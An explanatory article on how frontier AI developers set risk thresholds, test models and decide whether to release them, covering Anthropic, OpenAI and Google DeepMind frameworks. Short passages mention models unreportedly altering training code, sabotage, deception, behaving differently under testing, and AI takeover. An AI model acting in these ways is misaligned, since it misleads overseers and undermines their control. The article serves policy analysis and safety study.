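# How AI developers decide whether to release models with concerning evaluation results

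## What a release decision is and what a safety framework adds

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a newly trained model available, to whom, and under what protections. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models, test each new one before deciding. They look for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster and for signs that the model behaves in ways nobody asked for. When a test result is worrying, the developer has to weigh it against the good the model could do, the revenue it could bring in, and the chance that a competitor will soon release something similar anyway.

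Usually one company builds the model, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release it. Developers know this is awkward. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, conceded that "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy".

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have tried to deal with this partly by writing rules in advance. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and how it will decide. Frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. Anthropic's first framework (2023) was meant for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left bias, misinformation and privacy to the company's other policies.

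### From training to release

A developer first pretrains a model by running a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) until the network predicts text well. Further training gets the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, which may behave differently from the version it releases.

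Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking the developer. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that they can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. So a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app has far more control over how the model is used than one that publishes them, and theft of the weights is a risk in itself.

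Testing goes on during training as well as after it. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do when it tries. An alignment assessment is a test of how it tends to behave, including whether it deceives or acts against instructions. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, whether by changing the model, screening what users ask of it or protecting its weights. When the developer releases the model it normally publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the release decision. (In 2023 Anthropic still used the older name, model card.)

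At the end of all this the developer has roughly six options:

- Release with ordinary protections. Anthropic's minimum in 2023 included a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, a way for users to report problems, and a classifier, meaning a second model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content.
- Release with added safeguards, such as stricter classifiers, heavier security around the weights, or a rule that someone must keep logs of what the model produces for at least 30 days.
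- Limited release, in which only selected users get the model. Anthropic's example was a risky biology capability with a use in cancer research, which it might offer to a small group of vetted researchers.
- Internal deployment only. Staff use the model for research or coding and nobody outside gets it.
- Delay, until safeguards are ready or more testing has settled a doubt. Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a long gap between training and deployment.
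- Cancellation. If a model overshot the next safety level during training, Anthropic planned to lock down the weights at once and have senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

Limiting a model to internal use is often less cautious than it looks, because employees can misuse it too and internal tools may carry fewer restrictions than the public product. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, wrote that a developer should not deploy a model at all, even to its own staff, if it can't stop users from getting the model's help with bioweapons. Anthropic likewise applied its stricter deployment rules to internal use. Shelving a model doesn't remove the risk either, since someone could still steal it.

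### Dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour

A concerning test result can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon and spot their mistakes along the way. The model may follow instructions and do nothing harmful on its own, but the danger comes from the person using it.

The result can also be about what the model is inclined to do. Suppose a company has a model write the code that trains its next model, and the model makes changes nobody requested and leaves them out of its report. The problem is the model's own conduct, so it would exist even if every user were honest.

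The first kind of result calls for barriers between the capability and the people who would abuse it: refusals, classifiers, access checks and security against theft. Those barriers do little about the second kind. A filter for weapons questions won't detect sabotaged training code. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July treats the two separately. For misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, it recommends limits on what models can access inside a company, code review, monitoring of what the models do, and evidence that they are not prone to deception or sabotage. Developers can also retrain the model, but they then have to show that the behaviour is gone, not just harder to detect.

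Tests of capability and tests of behaviour can also mislead in different ways. A model may fail a capability test only because of poor elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out its full ability, or pass because it has memorised similar problems. In a behaviour test, a model can recognise that it is being tested and adjust its conduct, so good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

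The two questions are still connected. A badly behaved model that can't carry out a plan is mostly a nuisance, and Anthropic accepts that an early argument for safety may rest heavily on what the model can't do. That argument weakens as models become more capable.

Refusals show why it helps to separate whether a model is dangerous from whether the deployed product is safe. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's willingness to refuse had no bearing on whether it counted as dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model with dangerous knowledge would therefore need the stricter protections even if it always refused to share that knowledge. Anthropic considered refusals only later, when it assessed the safety of the deployed product.

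### The if-then idea

Under most safety frameworks, the developer promises that if a model can do X, it will not release the model until safeguards Y are in place. X is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

In the Carnegie Endowment essay's example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, because it is late to start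 building secure storage once the model exists.

When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it compared it to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft. But a car's engineers know roughly what they have built, whereas AI developers can't predict when a particular skill will appear, even though general progress is fairly predictable. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), asked his audience to imagine that each new car model had some chance of unexpectedly gaining a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. This unpredictability is why developers test frequently, rather than only testing the finished product, and commit to a response before they see a bad result.

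METR also saw a political advantage in this, because people who think AI could soon be extremely dangerous and people who think that worry is premature can agree to the same conditional promise. If the dangerous capability never appears, the promise requires little beyond testing.

Safety frameworks also had a more practical motive. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was a "forcing function", meaning that a company that has publicly declared a model unsafe without certain protections will try very hard to have them ready. By his account, the promise never had to be ironclad for this to work, as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

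One serious objection is that a conditional rule is only as reliable as the test of its condition. METR admitted at the outset that nobody might find measures that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. Testing has since turned out to be a large problem. Anthropic (2026) reported that in some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it was unsure whether they had passed it.

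Competition is another difficulty, because a careful developer that stops may just let a careless one take the lead. METR proposed an exception that would let a developer continue if it judged the risk from others unacceptable and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This disclosure is presumably meant to be uncomfortable, which is also a reason to doubt that many companies would make it.

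Expensive safeguards give a company a motive to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold that requires them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the reasons Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The rewrite dropped the implied promise to pause.

So far, the if-then approach has been better at getting safeguards built than at slowing or stopping releases. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the classifiers it switched on for relevant models in May 2025. The classifiers exist, but the explanation of why Anthropic built them is the company's own.

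### How the first frameworks took shape

The idea came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, who were advising several developers in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The RSP's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards that borrow from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, defined the stricter ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3.

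The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for improvements in method) at which real danger begins, and to run them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model just short of the trigger at one check would then reach the next check at about two-thirds of the danger point, still in time to stop. This margin depends on knowing where the danger point is. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

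OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. Each model got one score before safeguards and another after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The score before safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI had to guard the weights. A model that scored above medium before safeguards could still be released if the safeguards brought its score down to medium, so the release decision depends heavily on how well the developer tests those safeguards.

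Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described three parts: identifying the capabilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm, testing regularly for early signs of them, and applying a mitigation plan when a model shows those signs. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. This version was looser than the other two frameworks because it did not tie each level to particular safeguards, which Google DeepMind would instead choose case by case. Dragan and colleagues also presented it as a complement to the company's alignment research, which deals with how models behave. The early frameworks were mostly about capability, so they would have given a developer less guidance on a disturbing behavioural result.

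Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in early 2025. According to the full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to proceed only if residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, stays below their thresholds. In the extreme, they agreed not to develop or deploy the model at all. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

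According to Williams and Freund, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted such a framework by March 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks to write rules for frontier developers.

### The steps of a decision

METR thought a good policy should cover five things: the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the tests, the response if capabilities exceed what the protections can handle, and a way for others to check that the developer follows the policy. For a particular model, developers turn these into a sequence of tasks, though they often do several at once and may have to return to an earlier one after a late finding.

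1. Set the thresholds, and say which safeguards each one calls for.
2. Test the model against them, with serious effort at elicitation.
3. Read the results, and decide what to do if they neither show that the model has crossed a threshold nor rule it out.
4. Choose safeguards, and have people try to break them.
5. Examine how the model behaves, and decide what any deception or other harmful conduct means for release.
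6. Bring in outside reviewers with enough access and time to find something.
7. Have the people with authority make the decision, and put the reasons on record.
8. Release the model, limit it, delay it or cancel it.
9. Revise the framework where it no longer fits the models or the risks.

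## Setting the thresholds that call for safeguards

Before a developer can promise to act on dangerous models, it has to say which abilities would make a model dangerous. Developers usually work backwards from a disaster they want to prevent. They describe who would cause it and with what resources, then look for the step where those people would normally get stuck. The threshold should describe the ability a model would need to get them past that step. Google DeepMind took roughly this approach in its 2024 framework.

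### Thresholds for biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because an amateur and a well-funded team get stuck at different steps.

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a weapon of a kind that already exists. Their main obstacle is a lack of know-how. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help them make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

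The higher threshold concerns a team that is already generally competent, with, for example, millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. To create something new with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, the team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist through the whole process, from design to release.

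"Normally" means in a world where the best AI models available are those from 2023. This baseline matters because if Anthropic instead compared each new model with the others available that month, a series of small improvements could get a team past the obstacle even though no single model seemed to make much difference.

Anthropic's 2025 wording was vaguer. It described capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme, and it covered radiological and nuclear weapons too. Testers had to decide how much uplift was substantial. Whether a model can replace a specialist is easier to check, but a model that did most of the specialist's job and left the team to struggle through the rest might not count. Each qualifier in a threshold gives a developer another reason to conclude that a model falls short.

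### No threshold for cyberattacks

Of Anthropic's other two thresholds, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the other covers automated research. None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, whereas cybersecurity was one of the four areas OpenAI scored in its 2023 framework. OpenAI's rules that year could therefore have blocked the release of a model that was highly capable at hacking but otherwise harmless, while the same model would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's current policy.

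The difference comes from the first step, picking the harm. A bad enough cyberattack could plausibly cause death and damage on the scale that Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to address. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it is much less clear that a cyberattack would qualify.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them anyway. Anthropic can still do so outside its thresholds, because it has other policies for lesser harms, and since April 2026 its framework has explicitly allowed it to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But the framework doesn't require it to act in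 such cases, so outsiders have much less to hold the company to.

### What crossing a threshold requires

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do as a company and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It commits only to its own plans.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Existing types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, access controls, rewards for finding flaws, and security against theft | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights |
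| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, how the company monitors them, and the overall risk | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
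| Automated research | Log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats; run ambitious security projects; assess alignment systematically; get outside review of its Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The gap between the two columns is small for existing weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the standard it proposes for the industry continuously. The gap is large for automated research, where the industry standard would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not get around and security at about SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic declines to guarantee unilaterally that AI that advanced would be safe.

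Some of these duties begin well before release. Security against theft matters as soon as the weights exist. The thresholds for misalignment and automated research mainly concern models used inside an AI company, where they could influence how the company trains later models. Much of the danger could therefore arise before a public launch. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

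Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds does not automatically stop development. The company promises to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors on highly capable models and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

OpenAI's 2023 rules automatically blocked a model's release or further development if it scored badly enough after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind's original framework did not specify a response in advance. The Seoul commitments let Meta, Microsoft and xAI each set their own thresholds.

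### Automated AI research

Automated research could cause trouble even if nobody is malicious, because the limited supply of skilled researchers would no longer slow research down. If AI systems could do the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, robotics or energy, the balance of power between countries could shift quickly. If they could do it in AI research, every other danger on the list might arrive sooner than anyone had prepared for. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because current models are probably strongest there and it is easier to assess than other fields.

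Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider it met, even if people were still doing part of the work, if AI dramatically accelerated progress. For that to count:

- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the previous rate. It compares the new rate with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest progress it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.
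- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to things like hiring or extra computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the growth in a year. In Anthropic's example, a developer trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of that power three times as effective. The effective scale of its models therefore grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of this growth into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

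Now suppose the developer's computing power still only triples. Better methods then have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which would ordinarily take three years (3 × 3 × 3). Research on methods therefore has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and widens it to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

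The researchers have to speed up even more, because they need computing power to run experiments and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the estimate to around tenfold. Cotra regards the estimate as very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

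Combining this model with Anthropic's example shows that a company could double the output of every researcher and still be far below the threshold. With twice the labour, discoveries would come about 1.4 times as fast. A year's improvement in methods would then contribute a factor of about 4.7 instead of 3, and effective scale would grow about 14 times, which is around 1.2 times the ordinary rate of progress.

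In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers could have taken to mean doubled productivity. In April, it specified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July, it addressed a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays flat or falls. Anthropic would not count that as meeting the threshold, which is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI at an ever faster pace. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

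### The November 2026 determination

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because either an expected or an observed acceleration can meet the threshold. METR (2026), summarizing its own tests, also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it too was uncertain.

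Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. In August it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read its published findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

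The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such measurement. Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR and Anthropic researchers had that evidence and were still significantly uncertain about what it meant.

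Letting expectations count allows a company to respond before much of the research has happened, rather than waiting for the trend to show up in test results. But the public then has to trust a forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it.

### Capability or risk

Anthropic's thresholds describe a model's abilities. A developer could instead set a limit on risk, which also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how the model tends to behave. The Seoul commitments set limits on risk, while OpenAI's 2023 scores, given before and after safeguards, combined elements of both approaches.

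Abilities are easier to test than risks. A team can find out whether a model solves a laboratory problem, but estimating the chance that someone will use the model to start an epidemic requires guesses about terrorists, the police and luck. A capability threshold also gives earlier warning, because the developer can notice the ability before deciding what to do about it.

The drawback of a pure capability limit is that it gives no credit for building a model more safely. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI progress forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A regime based on risk would reward those companies. The group thinks such a regime "would be ideal" if implemented well, but that it is less robust to government incompetence or malice because the assessments are so subjective.

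Anthropic considers both ability and risk. An ability triggers the process, and the company then has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. This seems sensible, since a developer needs something it can test for in advance but shouldn't treat two models as equally dangerous when only one has good protections. However, the risk assessment, which is the subjective part, comes at the end, when the commercial pressure to release is greatest.

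### Absolute or added risk

Suppose three companies already sell models that give would-be attackers the same dangerous help, and a fourth is about to release a model that does too. The fourth model's absolute risk, meaning the danger it poses after safeguards, may be high, but its added risk, which developers usually call marginal risk, may be low because attackers could use one of the other models instead.

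In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its current policy still requires it to assess absolute risk and admit when it is significant, but also allows it to argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers. If Anthropic relies on that argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

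Developers have good reason to consider how much risk a model adds. Withholding a model does little for public safety if people can get an equivalent elsewhere, and it still deprives everyone of the model's benefits.

Every company can make this argument about every other. Each release can add only a little danger while the total keeps growing, because each new model becomes part of the baseline against which the next company measures its own. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but what is unavoidable is hard to know when competitors release models partly in response to one another. The argument is also weakest for the leading company, since nobody else yet offers an equivalent model.

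Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic reporting both absolute and added risk, and this seems better than choosing one. Absolute risk measures how much danger the public faces. Added risk is more relevant to what one company can achieve by holding back, but only if the company is honest about how its releases affect other developers' releases.

### Fixed lines, arguments and safety margins

A developer can specify in advance which test results count as crossing a threshold and which controls it will then install. Anthropic has moved away from this in stages. In 2024 it replaced pre-specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger a response too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

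Anthropic had originally required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In the same update, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. In 2026 it also stopped writing lists of controls for future levels of capability, having come to consider such lists "overly rigid". It now has to make a strong argument that particular kinds of people, or the models themselves, won't cause a catastrophe.

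This flexibility makes a company's safeguards harder to verify. Anyone can check whether a company has installed the controls on a list, but judging an argument takes someone competent and independent. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would ideally have third parties decide. In early 2026 it argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still have been right, but a release decision should rest on an argument that adequately supports it.

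Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the point of real danger. Anthropic's original margin was a factor of six in effective compute. If effective compute grew 9 times a year, the ordinary pace in Anthropic's example, a model would use up that margin in almost ten months. At 81 times a year, it would take about five months. The margin therefore lasts the shortest time when progress is fastest, unless the developer keeps widening it.

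Anthropic dropped the fixed factor in 2024 and began using informal estimates of how further scaling would affect test results. It has since suggested that it may be sensible to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure and that require less demanding safeguards. This looks promising. METR already treats the existing threshold as an early warning, so it could think Anthropic had plausibly crossed that threshold while the risk of catastrophe remained low.

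### Whether risk assessment is good enough

All these choices depend on people being able to judge how dangerous a model is well enough to act on the answer. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that they can't yet. Westover criticizes a system in which a company must halt development until it satisfies outside auditors with a safety case, an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. This would be stricter than Anthropic's policy, which gives no outsider the power to halt anything.

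Westover mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies would then act as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Different auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

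Better tests would not fully solve the problem. Westover imagines a perfect test of whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, and argues that blocking only the deployments that fail it would still be a mistake. Thieves could take a company's algorithms or an unreleased model and use them anyway. A developer that waited until danger was close might also be less able to stop than it expected. Anthropic's experience gives some support to this worry. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

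Westover adds that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, but that slowing down now shows the company is serious because it requires a sacrifice.

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their illustration, a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research moves most of it to serving customers and to other research, such as safety. They roughly estimate that capping the share for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover,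 and would use the year to set up something more durable.

Auditors can check compliance with a cap on computing power without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A cap also slows development before anyone has crossed a threshold, and it covers research inside the company, where a rule about releases has little effect.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) assumes instead that the size of the risk depends on what developers do. Whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. If that assumption is right, a rule based only on computing power ignores much of what makes one release safer than another.

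A more basic reply is that a cap can slow the arrival of the next model but doesn't determine what a company should do with the one it has. A developer that kept to the 15% limit might still have a model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon, and would have to decide who gets it and with what protections. The critics more or less accept this. Westover agrees that risk assessment is important for deciding how fast to go, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government power to block releases even though contested judgement calls seem unavoidable.

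The two sides also partly agree about waiting periods. Amodei proposes that a significantly more capable model should not help improve future frontier models for perhaps its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would like a longer wait. These figures are very uncertain, like the estimate for the 15% cap, so the alternatives to risk assessment also depend on immature forecasting. Someone would also have to decide which models were significantly more capable, though that is easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

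The objection is strongest against the automated-research threshold, where the danger arises inside the company, the measurement is disputed and much of the evidence is secret. It is weaker against the threshold for existing types of biological weapon, because the ability is fairly concrete, safeguards such as classifiers already exist, and the danger comes from releasing the model to amateurs without them.

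## Testing a model against the thresholds

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would significantly help a science graduate build a biological weapon, since the only conclusive experiment would be to have someone try. Instead, testers give the model partial or harmless versions of the steps where such a person would probably get stuck. They also decide what score on each test should worry them.

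### From words to pass marks

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company published many of its pass marks. (Vetted users get Mythos 5.1. Everyone else gets the same model with stricter safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5.1.) These are some of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model:

| Threshold | Test | Mark | Result |
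|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | Two long virology tasks, planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Existing weapons | Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Existing weapons | Designing DNA that gets past gene synthesis companies' screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | One pathogen of ten |
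| Novel weapons | Modelling and designing RNA sequences from a small dataset | Mean above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Passed |
| Novel weapons | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |
| Automated research | Diagnosing faults that Anthropic's engineers had solved in the past | At least 85% | Below the mark |

Passing one of the biology tests does not mean that a model has crossed a threshold. Mythos 5.1 reached the mark on both novel-weapons tests, but Anthropic judged it to be below that threshold because it considers the tested skills necessary but not sufficient to replace a leading weapons specialist. A model that can't predict how a virus shell behaves is very unlikely to replace such a specialist, so a failure helps to rule the threshold out, but a model that passes may still lack the other skills the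 work requires. The 85% mark works the same way, since Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least that much, and potentially much more.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This complaint is fair because outsiders can't tell whether any result would change a developer's mind if the developer hasn't said which result would.

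Anthropic has also classed a worrying score as inconclusive. On a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic's reasons were that the test seemed too easy for current models and that the targets were simulated people. The second reason is reasonable, but it would have applied equally to a reassuring score.

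### Question sets and long tasks

Automated question sets take little effort to run, so a developer can use them on many versions of a model and compare the results. They mostly measure knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-builder needs, and they stop being useful once every new model does well. On the virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Claude Opus 5 0.55 and Mythos 5 0.59, all more than double the experts' average. The differences between the models are too small to mean much, and in an older version of the same test Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, by 0.59 to 0.56.

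The questions may also have been in a model's training data, so Anthropic used unpublished sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, for the two novel-weapons tests.

In a long agent task, the model uses tools and software to work towards a goal, sometimes for many hours. These tasks are closer to real work because the model has to plan and recover from its mistakes, but they are harder to grade. For example, the automatic grader for the DNA screening test can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work biologically, and Anthropic intends to retire the test.

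Grading is easier in computer security, where software can check whether an attack works. In ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The checking software awards up to 16 flags for progress from a crash to full control, and repeats the attack with the computer's memory laid out differently so that a memorised address won't work. Partial credit is useful because a model that gets stuck just before the end calls for more caution than one that can't start, but both would score zero on a pass-or-fail test.

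Models may do best on tasks that are easy to grade. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.1 did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the score is clear and feedback is plentiful. The model was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that a significant part of AI research resembles this open-ended and conceptual work, so high scores on easily graded tasks could exaggerate how close a model is to replacing researchers.

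Anthropic's fault-diagnosis test is meant to avoid this by using real problems from inside the company. The model receives the code, logs, documents and staff messages as they stood at a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem. Even so, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

### Expert red-teaming

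In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model's help with a catastrophic plan and rate the help it gives. Anthropic's scale for uplift runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Specialists rate the plan's feasibility on a separate scale from 0 to 3.

Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, which matters because the novel-weapons threshold is about replacing a world-leading specialist.

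Red-teamers can find things that nobody thought to write a question about. They caught Mythos 5.1 giving guessed doses and making scaling errors of about tenfold. However, a panel this small gives a very imprecise rating, as the chemists' disagreement shows. The result also depends on the user, since people who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward. An expert can therefore only estimate how much the model would help a novice.

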